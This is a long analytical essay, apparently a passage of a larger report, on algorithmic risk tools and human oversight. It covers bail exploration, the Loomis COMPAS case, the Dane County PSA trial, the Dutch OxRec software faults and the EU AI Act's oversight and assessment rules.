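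Nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. In the American bail cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analyses, judges released 69 percent of defendants without bail. They set bail for the other 31 percent, and 45 percent of that group were eventually released. About 17 percent of all defendants therefore stayed in jail. A policy might wrongly estimate that 40 percent of a certain group would miss their hearings, when the true figure is 15 percent. If it recommended detaining the whole group, there would never be any record showing that the estimate was wrong.

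Old records cannot easily fill the gap. Judges respond to things no database contains, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore such things may be badly biased. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains that fixed risk tools create another difficulty, because they turn scores into recommendations by a set rule, while earlier methods of learning from records need some randomness in past decisions. For example, the importance weights used for the AI Clinician divide by the probability that the old policy chose an action, and under a set rule that probability is zero for every recommendation except one.

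Exploration would supply the missing evidence, but it treats similar people differently. Suppose a bail policy acts at random in 5 percent of cases, choosing detention half the time. Among 1,000 defendants whom it would otherwise release, it would jail about 25 to improve its estimates. A judge could not give any of them a reason based on their own case. UCB and Thompson sampling explore more selectively, but a defendant's treatment would still depend on how many similar people came before him. *Fairness in Learning* (2016) proves that contextual bandits can learn exponentially more slowly when they must meet a formal fairness requirement.

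The objection is much weaker for rides than for detention. Random detention takes away freedom the defendant would otherwise have kept, whereas a client who gets no ride is no worse off than before the programme. The office cannot afford rides for everybody, and randomly choosing who gets scarce help is a familiar way to test it, as in the reminder trial.

The reward is also more contested than in medicine. Few people dispute that a sepsis patient should survive, but people disagree about how many missed hearings a court would have to prevent to justify jailing one person who would have appeared. The choice of reward matters even when every estimate is correct. Ensign and colleagues assume that an area with 52 percent of the crime should get 52 percent of the police. A bandit rewarded for each discovered incident would send all the police to the area with the higher rate, 11 percent, because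 this maximises its score. Elected officials should decide whether residents live under such a policy, and a technical audit can only make sure that the officials know they are making that decision.

### The case for controlled exploration

Using a fixed rule is also an experiment on people in a sense, but nobody learns from the result. A rule that wrongly detains a whole group will keep doing so, and it will look sound because no contrary evidence appears. Planned exploration can reveal the mistake. In the urn example, sending the officer to a randomly chosen area each day would eventually show that the crime rates are equal. A police force could assign a tenth of its patrols this way and estimate crime rates from those patrols alone.

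The American tax authority offers a working precedent outside criminal justice, though an unnecessary audit is a far smaller burden than a night in jail. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), written by researchers who collaborated with the authority for several years, describes a bandit that selects tax returns for audit. It looks for returns that are likely to yield money while still producing an unbiased estimate of how many taxpayers fail to comply. The estimate is less precise as a result, but the researchers can adjust how much precision to give up. They report that the authority was incorporating results from this and related research into its selection methods.

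For bail, the most defensible experiment would only make decisions more lenient. A court could release a few randomly chosen defendants whom its rule would have detained, excluding anyone accused of serious violence. By the same standard calculation as for the sepsis doses, about 25 releases would usually be enough to show that a group's rate of missed hearings is 15 percent rather than the 40 percent the rule estimates. If the rule's estimate were right, about ten of the 25 would miss their hearings, and some might commit new offences. Those are real harms, but the alternative may be to detain hundreds of people because of an error that nobody can see. A judge deciding a single case could not run this test, so a legislature or a senior court would have to authorise it beforehand, with a limit on the number of releases and someone outside the court to count the results.

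## State v. Loomis: risk scores under a judge's supervision

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, concerned COMPAS, which is a fixed, proprietary risk score, not an RL system. The case is still relevant to RL because the sentencing judge was in much the same position as a doctor advised by a learned dosing policy. The judge made the final decision and could reject the score, but he could not see how it had been calculated. The court accepted this arrangement largely because it expected judges to use their discretion. Researchers have since studied what judges do with such scores.

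### The sentence and the appeal

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

Judge Scott Horne received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten, and all three scores were high. In the same report, the Department of Corrections warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out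 probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five more under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had denied him due process in three ways. Its secrecy kept him from checking that the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. It described groups, although he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account. Judge Horne refused the request, explaining that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his other findings and would have passed the same sentence without it.

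### What Loomis could and could not examine

Loomis had the same assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. The justices thought this distinguished his case from earlier ones in which judges relied on reports the defendant never saw.

Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighted the answers to its questions, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. If the number of arrests on his record had been wrong, he could have corrected it but would not have known whether the correction should change his score. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

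Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis contended that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise his score. The state replied that COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same sex, which would probably lower it. On the state's account, if a man and a woman gave identical answers that indicated more risk than those of 55 percent of men and 75 percent of women, the man would score six and the woman eight. The justices upheld the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, but they did not establish which account was correct.

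The three bars shown to a judge gave no information about how accurate the COMPAS scores were. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS for its correctional officers in 2012, but nobody had completed a study of its accuracy in the state when the court ruled. Results from elsewhere were mixed. A 2007 report for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. In a second California study in 2010, the general score reached 0.70 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not about 70 percent of the time. That met the conventional standard, but the violence score fell short of it.

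### The ruling and its warnings

All the justices who heard the case agreed that Judge Horne had not violated Loomis's rights. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score within limits. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

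- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
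- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court left it to judges to apply these warnings. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with a score in about 10 percent of cases, and the justices expected judges to use similar discretion. But a judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority offenders does not know how much to discount a particular score.

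Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, so that an appeals court would have something to review. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, although in her view it "needed all the help it could get".

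The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

The same limits would restrict a learned policy much more than a risk score. A policy that recommended prison or probation would be recommending an outcome that the justices said a score must not determine. A judge could follow the recommendation only if he had enough other reasons for the same sentence, so the policy would be of no use when it found a better sentence for reasons no judge could see.

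### A randomised trial in Dane County

The justices assumed that judges would give a score its proper weight. An experiment in another Wisconsin county tested whether a score improves a judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is also a fixed score, but its method is published. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A set formula then combines the ratings with other considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return.

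A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history. Otherwise the judge decided without it. Court staff calculated the PSA for both groups, so the researchers could compare all the decisions with its recommendations. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report these results for the first 1,891 cases:

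| Judge's decision | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail, whatever the recommendation | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout apparently changed individual decisions in both directions, and the changes cancelled out in the overall rate of cash bail. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, so the printout probably changed at least one decision in 18. Nobody could tell from a single case whether the printout had changed the decision. For the same reason, Judge Horne may well have been right that his sentence would have been the same, but neither Loomis nor the justices could test that claim.

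To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. A judge can release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The second kind never appears in the records, but random assignment lets the researchers compare how often it happens with and without the printout. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. With the printout, the judge gives signature bonds to 520 people who then cause no trouble, compared with 500 without it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond, whatever that number is, so about 20 fewer of them must have faced cash bail with the printout.

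Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in either kind of error. A rough calculation from Imai and colleagues' published counts, without the later paper's adjustments, gives about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the printout if the outcome is a new crime, and about 8 more if it is a missed hearing. Each figure could be off by about 70 in either direction, so these counts alone don't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Both papers use interim data, and results from one county may not hold elsewhere.

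The researchers also estimated that many more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily if the PSA's recommendations had decided every case. This supports the Wisconsin justices' trust in discretion, because the judge's freedom to disagree protected people from an overly severe tool. But the judge did about as well without the tool, so the finding is weak support for introducing it.

### Virginia judges and laboratory experiments

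Evidence on sentencing is less direct because the main study did not assign scores at random. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) measured what changed when Virginia judges began to receive risk scores in felony cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues group it with studies that use score cut-offs, or differences in when courts adopted a score, instead of random assignment.

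In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that the Virginia judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, though the judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. If a judge adds a month to one sentence for every month taken off another, the prison population stays the same, and crime falls only if the people held longer would have committed more crime than those released earlier. There was no net reduction in the prison population, although Virginia had told its judges that the scores were meant to reduce it, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson published by HDSI (2021), a Harvard data science initiative.

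Stevenson and Doleac also found that the judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had aims other than reducing reoffending. A judge may, for example, be lenient with a 19-year-old she considers less to blame, although youth usually raises a risk score. Sentencing also has to reflect what the offender deserves, so her leniency may be justified even though someone who measures only reoffending would count it as a mistake.

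Laboratory experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen avoid part of this problem by asking people to predict outcomes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarises the results. Advice from an algorithm could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were poor at judging which of its predictions to reject. An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a person working alone predicts 60 of 100 cases correctly and the algorithm predicts 70 correctly. When given the algorithm's advice, she follows it in 80 cases and overrules it in 20. If she chooses those 20 no better than at random, the algorithm will have been right in 14 of them. She ends with 62 correct predictions, two more than on her own and eight fewer than if she had always followed the advice.

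Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. In a later experiment on simulated decisions, seeing a risk score made people give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, without noticing that they did. These experiments are weaker evidence about courts than the Dane County trial, since lay participants have neither a judge's experience nor a defendant in front of them. But they cast doubt on the distinction between considering a score and relying on it, because a judge who believes she has only considered it may be mistaken.

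### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including the *Loomis* ruling. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an agency can satisfy these by having an employee approve each result. Fourteen stress human discretion, as the Wisconsin justices did. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the person can overrule the system, understands it and considers all the relevant facts. Judges can already overrule risk scores. Explanations have often failed to help people detect errors, and training has not eliminated automation bias. Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for.

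Green adds that the policies can cause harm themselves by making a poor tool look safe enough to adopt. They also direct blame at the person using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who bought the system and decided how officers would use it were more responsible than those who followed its output.

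Green thinks the reasoning in *Loomis* is circular. The justices praised risk scores for their potential to improve sentencing, but approved this one because it had not affected the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that may never change a decision, and if it may change one, the defendant needs some assurance that it is good enough. A score used only for corroboration could still have some value, because a judge might look at the file again when the score contradicts her view, but it would then affect some sentences, and its accuracy would matter in those cases.

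Green's claim about people's abilities is broader than the evidence. In Dane County, the judge's departures from the PSA led to better decisions than always following it would have. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff caught many of a tool's errors, and the intensive care physicians in the London simulation stopped 83 percent of dangerous doses. But in other American courts, judges have often overruled recommendations to release people, which increased detention, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Whether discretion helps seems to depend on the tool, the people and the kinds of error, so an agency has to test it in its own setting.

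### What judges know and how appeals work

Defenders of judicial discretion can point out that judges have information a score leaves out. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there. This information may explain why the judge did better than the PSA alone. At sentencing, a judge can also hear the defendant speak and ask about a fact that seems wrong.

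Judges, unlike software, must also answer for their decisions. In Wisconsin, a judge must explain a sentence, and an appeal court can overturn it if the explanation is missing or rests on an improper factor. If Judge Horne had said only that COMPAS rated Loomis as dangerous, the sentence would probably have been overturned. Banning the scores would also leave defendants subject to judges' intuitions, which can be opaque too.

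But an appeal also reviews only one case. The defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and the appeal court starts with a strong presumption that the sentence was reasonable. If COMPAS rated a whole group too high, each sentence in that group could still have a sound written explanation, and no single appeal would reveal the pattern. Finding it requires records of scores and later offences for many people, which an outside body can demand, as in the inspection of a Dutch probation score. New York's criminal justice agency had used such records to study COMPAS, but Wisconsin had not.

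### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes to move the burden from the judge to the agency that wants the tool. The agency would have to publish a written justification before adopting it. The proposal would rule out some uses, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted, given the stakes. A trustworthy tool must have done well in rigorous tests, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection.

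| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If the agency plans for people to oversee the tool, it must also show that they can. Green suggests running experiments first with lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the judges or officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city departments to follow a similar process before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool, for example by checking whether they overruled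 it more often for one racial group.

By this standard, COMPAS as Wisconsin used it in 2013 would probably belong in the top right cell. Sentencing needs a great deal of discretion, the method was secret, and the state had no validation study of its own. The PSA is a better candidate for the bottom right cell because its method is public. Dane County would then need evidence that the PSA improves decisions, and the interim results do not provide any.

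The proposal would be hard to carry out. An agency can measure whether a bail tool reduces missed hearings, but to evaluate a sentencing tool, officials would first have to agree on what makes a sentence better. Elected councillors might also approve a weak tool because they expect it to be tough on crime. Laboratory studies may mislead, since judges may behave differently when a real person's freedom is at stake. The Dane County researchers planned to assign cases for about 30 months and follow each person for two years. A court that wanted evidence of this quality would have to let judges use the tool before anyone knew whether it helped. It could limit the risk by giving judges the tool in only half of the cases, as Dane County did.

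## OxRec: what an inspectorate found in Dutch probation

The Dutch probation service uses OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which is a fixed risk score, not an RL system. Unlike COMPAS, OxRec has a public formula. Officers began using it in 2018, and the software gave them wrong percentages from the start. Nobody noticed the errors until government inspectors read the code in 2025.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (Inspectorate of Justice and Security) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") on 12 February 2026. The Inspectorate belongs to the ministry responsible for probation and is separate from OxRec's Oxford developers and the three probation organisations that use it.

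### From thirteen answers to a percentage

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people. An officer interviews the client, consults people around him and checks his records. She then answers 13 multiple-choice questions about his sex, age, time in detention, current and earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol use, drug use and mental health.

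OxRec uses the answers to estimate the probability that the client will commit any new offence, and a violent one, within one and two years. A two-year risk of any offence below 30 percent counts as low, and 50 percent or more as high. For violence, the limits are 10 and 30 percent. The probation officer makes the final judgement and may depart from the score if she gives reasons. Her report, with the OxRec result, goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention it.

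The developers derived the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, using a standard statistical method called Cox regression. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total, and models of this type convert the total into a probability:

risk = 1 − S^exp(total)

S is the share of people with a total of zero who have not reoffended by the end of the period. The weights are published, so anyone with a calculator can follow the arithmetic. For violent offences, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. Since exp(−1.364) is about 0.26, women in the model reoffend violently at about a quarter of the rate of men with the same answers. Drug misuse multiplies the rate by about 1.5.

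### Faults in the software

The inspectors compared the program code with the published model. They found three faults, and the code's version history showed that all three dated from 2018:

1. The software swapped the formulas for people in detention and people who were not detained. Its estimates were therefore too low for the first group and too high for the second.
2. It treated people detained for less than six months as not detained.
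3. It used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems, instead of 0.571, when estimating the risk of any new offence. This made the estimate too low.

Suppose the same answers should give 53 percent for a prisoner and 47 percent for someone who was never detained. With the formulas swapped, the prisoner gets 47 percent and drops from high to medium risk, while the other person rises from medium to high. Both figures look plausible to an officer. The wrong drug weight has a smaller effect. By the formula above, it turns a risk of 50 percent into 48, which still moves the person from high to medium.

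For short-term prisoners, the two faults happened to cancel out. The software wrongly classed them as not detained, but because the formulas were swapped, it then applied the correct formula for prisoners. Fixing only the swap would give these people the wrong formula, so anyone repairing the software has to retest the whole program after each change.

OxRec also lacked two inputs of the original model. The probation organisations left out migration background because using it would have violated the constitutional ban on discrimination. They left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because they had no Dutch data on it. The software fills both gaps with fixed values. It gives every client 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had one, and it assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness. A client with psychosis therefore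 gets too low an estimate, and the officer has nowhere to enter the diagnosis. The inspectorate considers fixed values normal for calculating a whole population's risk, but wrong for assessing individuals. The developers could have retrained the model without the two inputs, which would have adjusted all the other weights.

### How many assessments were wrong

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each one twice, as the developers intended and as the probation software did it:

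| Risk category given by the software | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

OxRec's percentages were always at least slightly wrong. In predictions of any new offence, underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and overestimates 6.2, and some errors exceeded 15 points.

The category was therefore wrong for about 21 percent of possible combinations, but the inspectors did not calculate the share of real assessments that had the wrong category. Their simulation counts a combination that describes thousands of clients the same as one that describes nobody. Their press release, which Privacy-Web reproduces, nevertheless refers to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations".

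The simulation also can't show which kind of error was more common among real clients. The software underestimated the general risk in 75 percent of combinations, but most of the simulated cases probably involve people detained for six months or more, whose risk the swap understated, because three of the four options for time in detention are in that range. Officers also use OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who never went to prison, whose risk the swap overstated. If most clients belong to these groups, the software may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it.

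The inspectors also treated the full Oxford model, which includes migration background, as correct. Some of the 21 percent may therefore come from the deliberate and legally necessary decision to leave that input out.

### Swedish weights and Dutch clients

The Swedish prisoners had been in custody between 2001 and 2009. Before the launch, the probation organisations asked the Oxford developers to test OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers lowered everyone's estimate in the same way. This corrected the average but left the relative weights unchanged, even though the Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish group and reoffended less.

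Definitions also differed between Sweden and the Netherlands for 11 of the 13 inputs. For example, having a job meant earning money for at least four hours a month in Sweden, while Dutch officers also count voluntary work and caring for children. On the accuracy measure used in the Californian studies of COMPAS, where 0.5 is no better than chance, OxRec scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

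The version in use would probably score lower than even 0.68, because the developers tested the model itself, while officers worked with a program that applied it wrongly. Nobody has published a test of how well that program's percentages predicted reoffending.

Seena Fazel, one of the developers, told NL Times (2026) that the flawed predictions came from errors in the local software, which the developers had no part in. He also denied that the algorithm "relies" on older Swedish data. His first point is fair for the three coding faults but not for the missing inputs, because the developers' own Dutch test had already left them out and supplied the figure of 30.75 percent. The overall level of risk does come from Dutch data, but the relative importance of age, drugs and income still comes from the data on Swedish prisoners.

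### Neighbourhood, income and privacy law

In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a professor at Maastricht University, examined the research behind OxRec and warned of ethnic profiling, as the university reported in *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*. Some Dutch neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a neighbourhood score can partly reveal ethnicity even if nobody asks about it. Answering questions from a member of parliament, the minister said that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race or origin (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020). He gave no evidence that it did not also select by race or origin, which a socio-economic score can do.

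The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use them only under strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The inspectorate found that nobody had compared OxRec with and without the two variables, and concluded that its current use was prohibited.

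The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Such a small effect limits the possible harm, but it also suggests that the score adds little accuracy and is therefore harder to justify. Two points can still move someone from 49 to 51 percent and into the high-risk category. The inspectors did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores than comparable clients, so they established a breach of the conditions and a risk of discrimination, but not its extent.

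The organisations had also broken European privacy law, which requires an impact assessment before anyone uses personal data for this kind of profiling. Their assessment covered the advisory process as a whole but did not mention the algorithms.

### Officers and the coin toss

Probation policy describes OxRec as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement, but the training gave the tool more weight. A podcast from the service's academy told staff to use both the score and their own judgement, but added that the latter was as reliable as flipping a coin. It also suggested that an officer who judged the risk to be medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was a point or two below the limit for medium risk, and adjust their judgement accordingly.

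The inspectorate cites no measurement to support the comparison with a coin. An officer's review could not protect anyone from a faulty score if the comparison were accurate, but if it is wrong, the training discouraged officers from using knowledge that could have exposed the fault.

The software made independent judgement harder as well. It showed officers the result just before asking for their final assessment, which can anchor that assessment to the score. It did not show them the weights, so they could not tell which answers had raised a client's risk. The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own view, or that it could decide a doubtful case. Others said that they still had to justify their whole assessment and could depart from the score.

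Officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78 percent of cases. This does not show how often the score changed their minds, because an officer may have reached the same conclusion without it. Officers disagreed with OxRec in the other 22 percent, or more than 9,500 cases a year. If someone had collected these disagreements, they might have shown officers repeatedly raising the risk ratings of prisoners and lowering those of people outside prison, which would have pointed to the swapped formulas.

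### Warning, pause and replies

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The probation organisations start using OxRec |
| 2020 | Van Dijck warns of ethnic profiling, and the organisations take no measures against it |
| July 2025 | The inspectors report their first findings to the organisations' directors |
| Autumn 2025 | The organisations correct the swapped formulas |
| 12 February 2026 | The inspectorate publishes its report, and the organisations pause OxRec |
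| August 2026 | The official algorithm register still lists OxRec as "in development" |

Seven months passed between the first findings and the pause. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in that period. State secretary Claudia van Bruggen told parliament that the organisations needed the time to prepare new working arrangements (Van Bruggen, 2026, in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*). Officers now assess risk without the score, and colleagues check their work.

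Jessica Westerik, a director of the probation service, called the conclusions "confronting" and valuable, according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* (2026). DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that she could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of OxRec, but thought it very unlikely. She also said the service had taken the 2020 warning very seriously, and that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. The human rights institute applies a higher standard than relevance, since it also asks whether the benefit justifies the unequal effect.

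The Ministry of Justice and Security expressed regret in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The ministry says nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because an officer's judgement can't be reconstructed. In a second set of answers to parliament, Van Bruggen (2026) said she knew of no one who had demonstrably received an unjustly harsh punishment because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance, since nobody has traced the effects of the errors.

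The ministry is probably right about the officers' judgements, but it may not be right about the scores. The inspectors noted that the organisations could have retrained OxRec on the data they had collected since 2018, which suggests that the clients' answers still exist. If so, the organisations could recalculate the scores, identify everyone whose category was wrong, and review their cases, starting with people who are still in prison or under supervision.

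The ministry wants officers to use OxRec again once the organisations have checked the whole program, investigated the disputed inputs and made the necessary improvements. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a new validation is under way. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. By early October, neither the report nor a relaunch appears to have followed.

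### What the inspectors could examine

OxRec produced wrong scores for years even though its model was readable and a human made the decision in every case, so opacity is not the only reason for external review. Officers saw questions and percentages on a screen, whereas the inspectors had the source code and its history, the design documents, the training material and national figures on how officers used the score.

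An officer could hardly have discovered the errors from her own clients, because she often never learns whether they reoffend. Even if she did, she would need about 760 comparable clients, each followed for two years, to distinguish a true risk of 45 percent from an estimate of 40, by the same standard calculation as for the sepsis doses. Comparing the program with the published formula doesn't require knowing who reoffended, and a single prisoner's answers could have revealed the swap. Van Dijck was independent enough to look for problems and found an important one, but he worked from published research, which could not reveal a coding fault.

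The probation organisations could have run the comparison themselves, as could a defence lawyer with the published formula and the client's answers. Routine software tests might have found the swap before the launch. But the organisations had made no one responsible for maintaining the algorithms, and expertise was scattered among them. External review helped partly because it gave someone the task of checking the score.

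A hospital could make a similar mistake by loading an adult dosing policy into the software for children. If the policy were a table, like the AI Clinician's, an inspector could compare it with the original line by line. For a neural network, the developer would have to supply test cases with known correct outputs, and someone would have to run them on the hospital's installation after every update.

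## When the law requires an outside assessor: the EU AI Act and Canada's directive

No outside body had to approve OxRec before probation officers began using it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, will require an outside assessment of some systems it classes as "high-risk". A sepsis policy that a company sells to hospitals would normally need one. A tool for predicting reoffending is also high-risk, but its provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, may do the assessment itself. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

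### Article 14 and the human overseer

Both systems will have to meet Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
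- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system, which the EU AI Act calls the deployer, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A deep RL policy could meet these requirements. Knowing what a system can and cannot do is easier than knowing why it chose one dose over another, and a provider could supply much of that knowledge by counting hazardous doses and describing the patients the records hardly cover. Overriding the policy is easy if it only recommends doses. Stopping a policy that controlled an infusion pump would need more thought, because a patient's blood pressure may collapse when the vasopressor stops. The safe state might be to keep the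 last dose running and sound an alarm.

The provision on automation bias is weaker. Training people about the bias has mostly had little success, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It leaves open whether the 83 percent that doctors caught in the London simulation would be enough, or whether a provider has to measure the rate at all. A regulator could argue that providers must measure it to show that oversight is "effective". Technical standards, which are late, may eventually specify a test.

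The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police. One overseer is enough for a system that recommends a dose or produces a risk score.

### A sepsis policy and its notified body

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it is sold. The AI Act builds on this rule by classifying a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment of it.

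A policy that recommends vasopressor doses for patients in shock would probably be in class III. The manufacturer of a class III device must normally also carry out a clinical investigation, which is a study with patients. An estimate from old records, like the one published for the AI Clinician, would rarely be enough.

The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system (the procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product). It also gets access to the training and test data, can demand further tests or run its own, and may inspect the trained model if no other check can establish whether the system meets the requirements.

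An assessor with these powers could still miss a fault like the four-hour time blocks if it accepted the provider's prepared records or lacked staff who know why the original times matter. The assessor has a reason to ask for those times, because the Act lists aggregation among the data preparation steps that a provider must manage.

The Omnibus adds a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body can apply to assess. One covers "AI systems that learn from their environment", which seems to describe RL, but the list doesn't mention RL or define the category. The AI Clinician learned from old records and then stopped learning, so it could equally count as a system that processes structured data, a category broad enough to include many ordinary prediction models. A hospital therefore cannot infer from the code that the assessor understood off-policy evaluation.

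If a policy keeps learning after release, the provider can define the permitted changes in advance and document them for the initial assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, any other substantial modification requires a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

A hospital that builds a policy for its own patients may avoid the notified body. Device law lets hospitals make devices for their own use under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. Such a policy would apparently avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties too, because the Act treats a device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment. This gap could matter because universities and hospitals have done much of the research on sepsis policies.

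### A reoffending tool and its provider

The rules on who assesses a tool for predicting reoffending apply only if the tool is an AI system and is not banned.

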